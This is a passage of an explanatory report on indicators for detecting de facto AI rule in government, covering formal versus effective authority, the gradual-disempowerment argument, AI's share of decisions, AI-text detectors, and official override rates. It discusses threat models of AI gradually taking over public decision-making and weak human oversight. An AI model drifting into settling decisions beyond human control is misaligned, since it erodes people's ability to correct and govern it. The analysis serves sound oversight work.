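# Indicators for detecting the emergence of de facto AI rule

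## What de facto AI rule means and why it would need detecting

De facto AI rule is a condition in which AI systems in practice determine most consequential public decisions, regardless of who holds legal authority. A consequential decision is a public decision that materially changes someone's rights, money, liberty or safety, or the rules that govern these. Examples include refusing a disability pension, setting a prisoner's release date and setting a tax rate. A country could come under de facto AI rule without amending its constitution. Ministers would still sign orders and parliament would still vote, but they would follow whatever the systems put forward.

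AI already plays a part in decisions of this kind. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), a trade-press report, describes US state governments using AI to help handle unemployment claims, court cases and permits. This is far from AI settling most government decisions, and it may never go that far. If it did, official records might not reveal it, because they mostly show who had the right to decide rather than whose judgement prevailed.

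### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, while effective authority belongs to whoever's judgement settles the matter. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls effective authority "real" authority, and models how different people can come to hold the two kinds in an organisation whose rules never change.

In their model a superior has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate studies the projects and recommends one. Either of them may fail to find out what the projects are worth. The superior finds out with probability *E*, and raising *E* takes costly effort. The subordinate finds out with probability *e*. A superior who knows the payoffs picks the best project and can ignore the recommendation. A superior who does not know them accepts the recommendation, because some of the projects are bad enough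 that choosing blind would be worse. The subordinate therefore settles the matter with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

and the superior keeps an unrestricted right to overrule the whole time. Put a benefits official in the superior's place and an AI system in the subordinate's. If the official has time to get to the bottom of one file in ten, and the system produces an informed recommendation on 95 files in 100, the system settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of the cases.

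Whether this is a bad bargain depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, *α*: the fraction of the best attainable payoff, *B*, that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. The superior's expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − the cost of finding out.

A little more investigation is worthwhile only while its benefit, *B*(1 − *eα*), exceeds the burden of the extra effort. This benefit shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or closer in aims to the official. So even a perfectly conscientious official will check a good AI system less than a poor one, and will overrule it less. An overloaded or hurried official will also overrule it less, because investigating takes too much time or effort, and from outside this looks the same as well-placed trust.

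The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model is a person with a career and private interests. Their formula still applies to an AI system that has neither, because any gap between what the system optimises and the office's goals has the same effect as a subordinate's private interests.

The last Merovingian kings of the Franks, in the eighth century, held formal authority but very little real power. In *The Life of Charlemagne*, Einhard describes a king with a throne, long hair, a single small estate and an ox-drawn cart, who received ambassadors and gave them answers "suggested to him, or even imposed upon him". The chief officer of the court, the Mayor of the Palace, ran everything at home and abroad. When King Theuderic IV died in 737, the throne stood empty for several years and the mayors went on governing, which is strong evidence that they already held effective authority. Yet they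 then put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. The historian Ian Wood considers royal authority insignificant from 719 onwards, but adds that the mayors' family, the Carolingians, seem to have thought they still needed a Merovingian to legitimise their own power and limit aristocratic opposition.

The arrangement ended when Pippin, the mayor who held the power, also became king. According to the Medieval Sourcebook's *Annals of Lorsch* (1996), he sent envoys to Pope Zacharias in 749 to ask about kings who had the title but no authority. The pope replied that "he who actually had the power should be called king". Childeric, the king Pippin replaced, had his hair cut off and went to a monastery.

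Nearly all of this testimony comes from the winning side. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, denies that Einhard, who wrote about seventy years after the event, is a reliable political commentator, and doubts whether the pope had any part in the change of 751. Testimony about AI has a similar weakness, because a ministry has reasons to say that its officials make the decisions, and a vendor may have reasons to credit its software. Political scientists who compile data on countries' effective rulers have to work around the same problem.

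### A benefit claim, step by step

A decision process consists of setting the options, drafting, choosing, approving, carrying out the decision and reviewing it. AI can be used at any of these steps. The table shows how one disability benefit claim moves through an imaginary office that uses AI at every step.

| Step | What the AI system does | What the official still does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the options | Sorts the claim into "pay", "refuse" or "investigate" and picks the evidence to request | Works through the queue in the order given |
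| Drafting | Reads the medical and wage records; writes the findings of fact and the reasons | Reads the draft |
| Choosing | Recommends one outcome | Accepts or changes it |
| Approving | Completes the form and marks it ready | Signs |
| Carrying out | Starts or stops the payment and sends the letter | Answers calls from the claimant |
| Reviewing | Summarises the file for the appeal and drafts the reply | Signs the reply |

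A lawyer who inspected this office would find every legal requirement met, since an authorised human decided the claim and another heard the appeal. But both worked from facts that the system had selected. An official could read the whole draft carefully and still have no way of knowing about the doctor's letter that the summary left out.

Parts of this office exist in different places. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI that analyses food-aid cases and flags possible problems, so software there helps to decide which households get a second look. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that AI will not replace the people who process claims, Robles (2026) reports in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*. Representative Nikki Budzinski complained, according to the same article, that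 some of the department's staff find the claims technology producing incorrect information. These statements can both be true, with people still processing claims but relying partly on machine output that is sometimes wrong.

Australia's Department of Social Services has committed to having a human check every AI output before anyone acts on it, according to AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a page that follows changes in the department's published statement on AI. The department also says that it does not use AI for activities that significantly affect individuals. The commitment to check outputs does not establish how long reviewers spend on each one, what else they can consult, or how often their checks change anything.

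### Three conditions that look alike

Suppose that caseworkers in some state sign almost every refusal their software proposes. That fact alone fits three quite different arrangements.

The caseworkers may be using AI only as a tool. In that case, they know the rules, the software saves them typing, and they sign the drafts because they would have written the same thing. When a draft is wrong, they change it.

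Alternatively, a person or a firm may be ruling through AI. The food-aid programme shows how the motive could arise. Under a recent US law, most states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent. One financial adviser told Blake that stricter verification could cut spending by making benefits harder to get, even for people who qualify. If a governor set the software's threshold for suspicion with that in mind, the governor would be making policy and the caseworkers who signed the results would be carrying it out. Effective authority would have moved from the caseworkers to another person. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that this should appeal to governments that prize control, because AI systems, as long as someone controls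 them, do not build independent power bases or defy orders out of personal conviction.

Under de facto AI rule, the pattern of refusals comes from the system's own outputs rather than from anyone's choice. A governor who wanted to know the state's policy on doubtful claims would have to look at what the system does.

The signatures on file are the same in all of these arrangements, so telling them apart requires asking who or what would have to change for the decisions to change. If the refusals changed when the caseworkers came to see disability differently, the caseworkers were using the system as a tool. If the refusals tracked the governor's wishes, the governor was ruling. If neither made much difference, but replacing one model with another under the same instructions did, the system's outputs were determining the decisions. Real offices will mix these arrangements, and an experiment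 this clean is seldom possible.

Elected officials answering for decisions they did not make is not a sign of AI rule. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) calls attributing responsibility to known, elected figures a "useful fiction" on which ordinary bureaucracy already depends. It argues that AI systems are not mere tools, but that responsibility must still ultimately lie with humans. A minister would therefore be accountable for an AI system's decisions in much the same way as for a clerk's.

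De facto AI rule also differs from human disempowerment. A parliament could knowingly hand every benefit decision to an AI system and keep the means to take the work back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not disempower people who keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They hold that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, but warn that formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Indicators therefore need to measure separately whether AI settles most decisions and whether people could still change that.

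### The gradual disempowerment argument

The January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues is the best-known argument that a society could drift into something like de facto AI rule without anyone intending it. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, and gives two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This need is easy to overlook because we have never seen it absent. The closest example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue, depends less on its citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them.

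AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken both pressures. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Because money buys political influence, and politics shapes culture and markets, a loss of human influence in one system spreads to the others. The end point is a humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This can happen without any AI plotting it, because each firm and ministry follows its own incentives, and those that hold back from using AI lose ground to their rivals.

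Kulveit and colleagues describe an intermediate stage for states, which they call relative disempowerment. Politicians ostensibly decide, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law is, while AI systems do much of the implementing. Kulveit and colleagues concede that such a state could bring "enormous boons", such as less crime, less petty corruption, and more efficient services. At the further stage, absolute disempowerment, the law might become incomprehensible to the people living under it.

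The argument depends largely on whether governments stay responsive because they depend on people, rather than because of law, habit and organised politics, and on whether people would push back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) disputes the second point. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse, and no serious opposition, conflict or change of heart slows or reverses the trend. Jedlička considers this technological determinism, and people have resisted many technologies in the past. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that the firms gaining from AI will use their money to shape the politics and opinion that might restrain them. Jedlička's objection seems right against any claim that the trend is inevitable, but there is still a case for detection, since people can hardly organise against a shift they cannot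 see.

Section 6.2 of *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes ways to see it. The political metrics are:

- the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether humans can comprehend it;
- the role of AI systems in legal processes, in policy formation and in the security apparatus;
- the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes.

The list includes no formulas, data sources or thresholds. The complexity of legislation is the easiest item to compute, using word counts and cross-references, but it reveals the least about who decides. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms bears most directly on that question, but measuring it would require showing that policy would have differed if the vote had gone the other way. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points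 lie.

### Why it might go unnoticed, and who would want to know

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped build a mathematical model of human agency, warns that the loss of human agency might have no "clear, dramatic moment" and might feel like a convenience. Each decision to delegate could make sense, yet thousands of them could add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that human control may decrease too subtly to detect before people have ceded authority.

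Public complaints might not reveal de facto AI rule either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which decisions by a system that optimises a known objective look more legitimate than an official's subjective judgement, and look most legitimate where the subject is too complex for humans to verify. This is a conjecture, without supporting data, about systems much more capable than today's. If it holds, complaints could fall even as oversight weakens.

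People who fear AI rule have reason to want to detect it, especially if they think it would be hard to reverse. Boudreaux gives three reasons to think it would be: the AI systems would have to give up power, people might have lost the skills to take it back, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

Others would welcome competent AI government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI might tie agencies more closely to the public will with less procedure, and that AI systems truly aligned to the public good would need less oversight. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws a related lesson from human agencies, that the benefits of delegation disappear if legislatures and courts intervene too much. But the case for less oversight depends on true alignment, which nobody can check without knowing which decisions the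 AI is settling. Supporters who want good AI government to be credited correctly or openly recognised in law need the same information.

### Indicators, false alarms and misses

An indicator is an observable proxy for something that cannot be observed directly. Effective authority leaves no direct trace, so every measure of it is a proxy and will sometimes be wrong. The errors are either false alarms, where the indicator shows AI rule but people are making the decisions, or misses, where AI is making the decisions but the indicator does not show it.

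The complexity of legislation can be a misleading indicator of de facto AI rule. An index of complexity would raise a false alarm over an unreadable tax code written by humans, and it would miss a short, clear statute that an AI system drafted and parliament passed without reading.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common de facto AI rule is. Suppose AI settles most decisions in 10 of 200 agencies. An indicator that catches eight of those ten, but also raises a false alarm at one in ten of the other 190, produces 19 false alarms and eight true ones. An inspector who answers every alarm will therefore usually find people in charge. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real cases. People who think AI rule is irreversible will accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, while those who value the benefits of delegation will be more concerned about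 needless interventions.

Researchers often choose a proxy because they can measure it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants, examined how AI use affects human empowerment. It focused on "situational disempowerment", a form that concerns individuals, because the researchers could tractably investigate it. They found AI writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. In user feedback data, the potential for disempowerment became more prevalent over time. The researchers could not say why, but an increase like this justifies a closer look. Because the study covers private users, it does not directly measure what happens in government offices.

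Publishing an indicator can change the thing it measures. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which a false belief that a bank is failing makes it fail, and notes that economic indices can help create the realities they are meant to describe. If an agency knows that inspectors count corrections to AI drafts, it can tell its staff to make extra, trivial corrections, such as fixing commas. The count would go up even though the AI system would settle as many claims as before.

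## The share of consequential decisions that AI makes or drafts

The most direct indicator of de facto AI rule is the AI share, the proportion of consequential decisions that AI makes or drafts:

AI share = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

The sums run over every consequential decision in some period. Decision *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *aᵢ* is 1 if AI made or drafted it and 0 otherwise. Setting every weight to 1 gives a plain count.

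The share is easy to calculate once an analyst has decided what counts as one decision, which decisions are consequential, when to credit a decision to AI, and how much weight to give each one. Two honest analysts who make these judgements differently can get very different shares for the same government.

### What to count

Suppose an official awards a parent a year of benefit and AI then authorises the twelve monthly payments. The AI share is zero if only the award counts as a decision, but 12 out of 13, or 92 per cent, if each payment counts too. One workable rule is to count each action that the person affected could appeal separately. This rule leaves out regulations, which nobody appeals in that way, so an analyst would have to count each adopted regulation as a separate decision.

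The threshold for "consequential" is also debatable. US agencies label some of their AI uses "high-impact", which brings extra duties, so an agency that does its own labelling has a reason to use the label sparingly. It may also apply the label badly. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needs better classifications for high-impact uses.

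### When a signed decision counts as AI's

If the AI share counted only decisions that no human signed, a government could reduce it to zero by having someone sign everything. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German company that supplies lenders with credit scores.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

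Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for its effects, the German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself the decision.

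The Court also worried about a loophole. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the lender usually could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The same reasoning applies to a benefits office. If officials refuse almost every claim that the software marks "refuse", the refusals count towards the AI share, whoever signs them. An analyst would therefore need to know how often officials depart from the AI's recommendation. The Schufa ruling also depended on evidence about behaviour. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the case then went back to the German court to establish whether the score had been decisive.

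The rate at which officials agree with the software is an imperfect measure of control, because officials who use it only as a tool may agree with it as often as those who defer to it. The finding in SCHUFA also concerned only low scores and refusals. It did not establish that a high score almost always secured a loan, so the system could determine refusals while people still decided which loans to approve.

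Drafts should arguably count for more. Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection of essays about Swedish public administration, argue that individual employees often find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to reject a decision that a system proposes. They say this makes the distinction between making a decision and supporting one meaningless in practice. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) adds that systems that retrieve, rank, summarise and draft can shift control through what they put on the record, omit or make the default.

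Publishing several figures would be more informative than arguing over one. A government could report the share of decisions with no human step, the share when decisions where officials nearly always follow the AI are added, and the share when everything else AI drafted is also included. A government with 5 per cent on the narrowest measure and 80 per cent on the broadest depends heavily on what its reviewers actually do.

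### Why Swedish automation was not AI rule

The best count of automated public decisions comes from the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The auditors surveyed government agencies, and the 13 that replied had made 148 million decisions about individuals and companies in 2019. Of these, 137 million (93 per cent) went through a process with some automation and 121 million (82 per cent) were fully automated, but none used AI.

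Computers therefore issued more than four-fifths of these agencies' decisions, but Sweden was not under machine rule, because the programs applied rules that people had written. Decisions on parental benefit would change if parliament altered the conditions and programmers updated the code, but not if one correct program replaced another, since both would apply the same conditions. A model trained on past cases is different because nobody has written down the rule it follows, and two models trained for the same job may produce different decisions about the same claimant.

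This defence holds only as far as the code matches the law. The agencies themselves said that translating legislation into code was critical to getting decisions right, and Vinge and Fjaestad call it naive to assume that the translation is neutral. Where a statute is vague, the programmer has to choose a meaning, and that choice then applies to everyone. People are therefore still in charge, but they are not always the ones voters elected. The auditors also found that the agencies did only limited monitoring of their fully automated decisions, so they were poorly placed to notice where the code differed from the law. However, automation had made decisions faster and treatment somewhat more equal.

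The Swedish figures also show why a register has to separate AI from other automation. Automated decisions have existed in Sweden since the 1970s. If an agency replaced its hand-written rules with a trained model, its automated share would stay at 82 per cent while its AI share rose from zero. Claimants might not notice the change, since a computer was already issuing their decisions.

### How weighting changes the answer

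Most public decisions are small, and the small ones are usually the easiest to automate. In a hypothetical local authority, AI decides all the permits and people decide all the child-custody cases. An analyst judges that one custody case matters as much as 200 permits.

| Decisions | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 9,500 | 1 | 9,500 | AI |
| Child-custody cases | 500 | 200 | 100,000 | People |

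In this authority, AI decides 9,500 permit cases and people decide 500 custody cases, so AI's share by count is 95 per cent. If each custody case is weighted as 200 permits, AI's share falls to 9,500 of 109,500, or 8.7 per cent. The two groups have equal total weight when a custody case counts as 19 permits, because 500 × 19 = 9,500. Anyone who gives a custody case more weight than that will conclude that people still decide most of what matters in this authority.

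The weight of 200 is a judgment. An analyst could instead base the weight on the money at stake, the time it takes to undo a mistake, or a survey of what residents would mind losing, and each would give a different number. The balance point is easier to defend because readers can compare it with their own view. A government that wanted a reassuring figure could always choose weights that produce one, so anyone who publishes a weighted share should also publish the unweighted share beside it.

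Rules are harder to weight than cases. Suppose AI also drafts the authority's new guidance on custody, and the analyst gives that document a weight of 50,000 because it will shape hundreds of cases. The AI share rises from 8.7 to 37 per cent, although people still decide every custody case. Some of this increase is double counting, because the guidance matters only through the cases it affects. Excluding the guidance would be worse, because the figure would then omit AI's influence through rules that it drafts and people apply.

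### Inventories and registers

US federal agencies have to list their AI uses every year. This is the best-known inventory of AI uses, but even its growth rate depends on the baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 across 56 agencies, up 105 per cent from 1,757 a year earlier. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* uses a 2024 baseline of 2,133, which makes the rise 69 per cent, and attributes part of it to expanded reporting.

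The total also mixes working systems with plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the uses, about half, had reached deployment or a pilot. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, object that many of the plans would hand sensitive government functions to AI.

The inventory counts uses rather than decisions, which is a bigger problem for measuring the AI share. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone uses AI. One entry might be a tool that two analysts open once a month, and another might sort a million claims, so the number of entries doesn't show what share of decisions AI makes or drafts.

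There are other gaps:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory. Defense officials told the GAO that their department had 378 AI uses as of February 2026.
- Agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, under the OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The chatbot that an official uses to draft refusals may therefore have no entry of its own.
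- Agencies left the category blank for many uses, FedScoop reports, and a surge of entries from NASA made science the most common category.
- The Department of Homeland Security's inventory has the required fields but little detail on how well its immigration-enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

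European registers have the same limit. The EU's AI Act provides for a database in which public authorities register their use of high-risk systems, though the section for policing, migration and border control is closed to the public. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, and British departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under a common standard. Citizens can use these lists to find out that a system exists and what it is for. Calculating AI's share of decisions would also require knowing how many decisions each system contributed to in a year and what happened to its recommendations.

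### Usage logs

Logs could fill that gap, because they record individual requests. An agency that kept its prompts, drafts and final letters could link each one to a case number and measure how much of the final decision came from the AI. It could also grade the kind of help officials asked for, distinguishing a caseworker who repeatedly asks "should I refuse this claim?" from one who asks the AI to check the arithmetic. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of private conversations with AI assistants, has a scale that could be adapted for this. A conversation reaches the "moderate" level of delegation if, for example, the user repeatedly asks what to do, typically three or more times, and the AI recommends specific actions instead of helping the user think the choice through.

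Outsiders, however, can seldom see such logs. Atkinson and O'Bryan make this point in arguing for a method that needs only published documents.

### Detecting AI-written official text

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) ran 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies each passage of a document and returns the fraction that looks AI-written. In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, the scores were close to zero. By early 2026 the average was 5 per cent for the US sources (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 11) and 7 per cent for the Chinese ones (2 to 12). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal.

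In the United States, the highest scores came from an army journal and the news pages of a defence research agency, which describe or discuss policy more than they make it. The sample from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, showed no signal. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, scored 13 per cent.

Atkinson and O'Bryan found no signal of AI drafting in the Federal Register, but this is weak evidence that people still write American rules. They selected documents that mention AI or related terms, so their sample would probably not have included a pipeline-safety rule drafted by AI. They also stopped collecting documents in April 2026. The maker of Pangram, the detector they used, partly funded the study, although Pangram did well in independent evaluations that the study cites.

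Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built a detector whose workings anyone can inspect. They took 1,400 human-written texts from each of the British and Swedish parliaments, all from before ChatGPT's release. An AI model summarised each text, and a model then wrote a new version from the summary. The detector gives every word and word pair an initial weight based on how much more often it occurs in the AI versions than in the human ones. Training then adjusts these weights. The detector labels a new text AI-written if its weights add up to zero or more.

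When Suvanto and colleagues ran the detector on whole texts, it flagged 6.5 per cent of Swedish motions in the 2025–26 session and 2.1 per cent of British written statements in early 2026. When they instead counted any text with at least one flagged paragraph, the shares were 9.4 per cent for the Swedish motions and 15.5 per cent for the British statements. None of the texts included any disclosure of AI use.

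Texts written before ChatGPT show how often the detector is wrong. It flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4 per cent of British statements from 2021, and nearly all of these must be false alarms. The average British statement has about twelve paragraphs, and the detector could wrongly flag any of them. Subtracting the false alarms leaves roughly 13 per cent, so the increase is real unless people's writing style has changed a great deal.

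Writing style can suggest that AI drafted a text, even without a trained detector. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the share of congressional press releases containing an unspaced long dash, which is common in AI-written text, rose from about 13 to 24.8 per cent in 2025. The dash became more frequent in about three-quarters of the 262 offices with enough releases to compare. It is not reliable evidence of AI use in any single release, since many people used it before AI models existed. The study also did not fully meet its own preregistered test.

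These methods all detect AI-written text, but this indicator concerns decisions. A Swedish motion, for example, is only a proposal from a member of parliament. A detector would flag an announcement that AI wrote after a minister had made the decision herself, and would miss a decision that an official got from AI but wrote up in his own words. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* warns that Pangram can also flag text that a person wrote and AI only edited. Detection is therefore best for finding trends and checking official disclosures. If an agency declares no AI drafting but the detector scores for its documents rise every month, an auditor has a good reason to ask for the logs.

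### AI-drafted regulations

Regulations deserve special attention because a single one can matter more than thousands of individual decisions. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the aim was "good enough" rules. At a staff demonstration, the presenter reportedly said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. One employee took the plan to mean that staff would proofread its output. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not been published at the time of the report.

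The document the AI produced at that demonstration looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it lacked the actual text for the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part with legal force. The AI had therefore drafted nearly all of the words in the rule but none of the legally binding text. The explanatory preamble still matters, because agencies have to show reasoned grounds for their rules, but a measure of AI drafting should treat the two parts separately.

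*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an experimental Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents to do so. A system that chooses which rules to propose for repeal influences the options as well as the wording.

Nobody outside government can yet say how many rules AI has drafted. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, writes in an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that US agencies use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it for particular rules. Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because AI wrote it must first find out that it did. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports former officials' warnings that courts may overturn actions associated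 with AI, which gives agencies another reason not to disclose its use. Some claims about AI use may also be exaggerated. One senior technology official dismissed the Transportation Department's claim to lead the government in using AI to write rules as "very much a marketing thing".

### Agents and the Emirates' plan

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal that a person has set, so it can complete a case as well as draft the decision. Nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI of some kind. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 article by a working group of officials, describes a shift from systems that support decisions to systems that act. Staff shortages also encourage this shift. After cuts at the US Agriculture Department, an IT official there called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will,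 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious published target. In April 2026 its government promised to move 50 per cent of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The same statement also describes AI as a partner that will "support decisions". The court in the SCHUFA case tried to distinguish between AI that makes decisions and AI that only supports them.

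A target of moving 50 per cent of services to AI agents does not measure AI's share of decisions, because some services make far more decisions than others. For example, a ministry might have ten services, one of which, visa renewals, accounts for 90 per cent of its decisions. It could meet the target by moving any five services to agents, but those five would account for more than 90 per cent of decisions if they included visa renewals and less than 10 per cent if they did not.

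Ministers have a strong incentive to report success, because the government will assess them on how quickly they adopt the new system. They will also help define success, because the implementation plan in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* has teams headed by the ministers or heads of each body set the targets and assessment indicators. The plan includes a first package of services and training for 80,000 employees. *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, a later report by Al Hammadi, describes officials still building the technology and data infrastructure. So far this is evidence that the government openly intends to reach a high AI share.

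### Adoption and disempowerment

The Emirates' government regards adoption as an achievement, and it could be right. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If programmers have AI write all their code, they may get more of what they want, faster. An official who sets clear criteria, has AI apply them to 10,000 files and checks the results may control policy better than one who relies on 50 clerks with their own habits. AI's share would be close to 100 per cent in both cases.

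The objection is correct, and no choice of weights answers it, because weights measure how much a decision matters, while the objection concerns who controls it. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, people's own reports of losing control, and tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors. It also suggests asking whether people can predict the system's behavior. An official who can say in advance which claims the AI will refuse, and why, is probably using it as a tool. One commenter replied that planted errors mostly catch the failures testers expect, and that reviewers may notice a mistake but stay silent for fear of liability.

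The AI share is still useful as a first screen. If AI makes or drafts few of a government's consequential decisions, even on the broadest measure, it is very unlikely to be settling most of them. The main exception is when AI shapes decisions without drafting them, for instance by choosing which options reach the people who do. A high share cannot establish AI rule, but investigators can use it to decide where to spend their time. The 13 Swedish agencies had automation in 112 decision processes. If AI came into use in six of those processes, and those six produced half of the agencies' decisions, auditors would know to examine them first.

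## How often officials overturn AI recommendations

When AI drafts most of an agency's decisions, an auditor will want to know the override rate, which is the proportion of AI recommendations that the responsible official changes or rejects. An agency that stores both the recommendation and the final decision can calculate it easily. The rate is harder to interpret, because a low one may mean either that the AI is reliable or that officials have stopped checking its recommendations.

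### The parts of the rate

The override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how officials respond to good and bad advice. The error rate, *e*, is the proportion of AI recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the proportion of wrong recommendations that officials detect and correct. Officials also reject some sound advice, and *f* is the proportion of sound recommendations that they reject. Together these give

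override rate = *e·c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Three imaginary offices each handle 1,000 AI recommendations and overturn 20 of them. In the careful office, the AI errs in 2 per cent of cases and staff catch every error. In the inattentive office, the AI errs in 20 per cent of cases and staff catch a tenth of the errors. In the arbitrary office, the AI errs in 10 per cent of cases and staff reject one recommendation in fifty at random.

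| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Errors let through | Sound advice rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Inattentive | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 | 2% |
| Arbitrary | 100 | 2 | 98 | 18 | 2% |

All of them would report the same rate, although the careful office lets no errors through and the inattentive one lets through 180.

Trends in the override rate are just as ambiguous. Suppose an office's rate falls from 8 to 4 per cent, and its staff never reject sound advice. The AI's error rate may have halved from 10 to 5 per cent while staff went on catching 80 per cent of errors, so that uncaught errors fell from 2 to 1 per cent of all cases. Or the AI's error rate may have stayed at 10 per cent while the share of errors staff caught halved from 80 to 40 per cent, so that uncaught errors tripled from 2 to 6 per cent of all cases.

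The formula also shows that the override rate can stay flat while the AI gets worse. If *e* rises by one percentage point, the override rate rises by only *c* − *f* points. Staff who cannot tell good advice from bad reject both equally often, so *c* equals *f* and the rate stays the same however bad the AI becomes. If an agency learns that its software malfunctioned for a month and the override rate did not change, its reviewers were probably not distinguishing good advice from bad.

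The override rate is more useful when combined with an independent audit of the AI's errors. Officials cannot have caught more errors than the number of recommendations they overturned, so the proportion of cases in which an error got through is at least *e* minus the override rate. If auditors re-decide a random sample of cases and find that 12 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, an office with a 2 per cent override rate let errors through in at least 10 per cent of cases. This calculation doesn't require estimates of *c* or *f*, but it does require agreement about which recommendations were wrong, and experts may disagree about a borderline disability claim. Experiments that plant errors among the cases, which the next section covers, measure the catch rate directly.

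### Rare intervention by Congress

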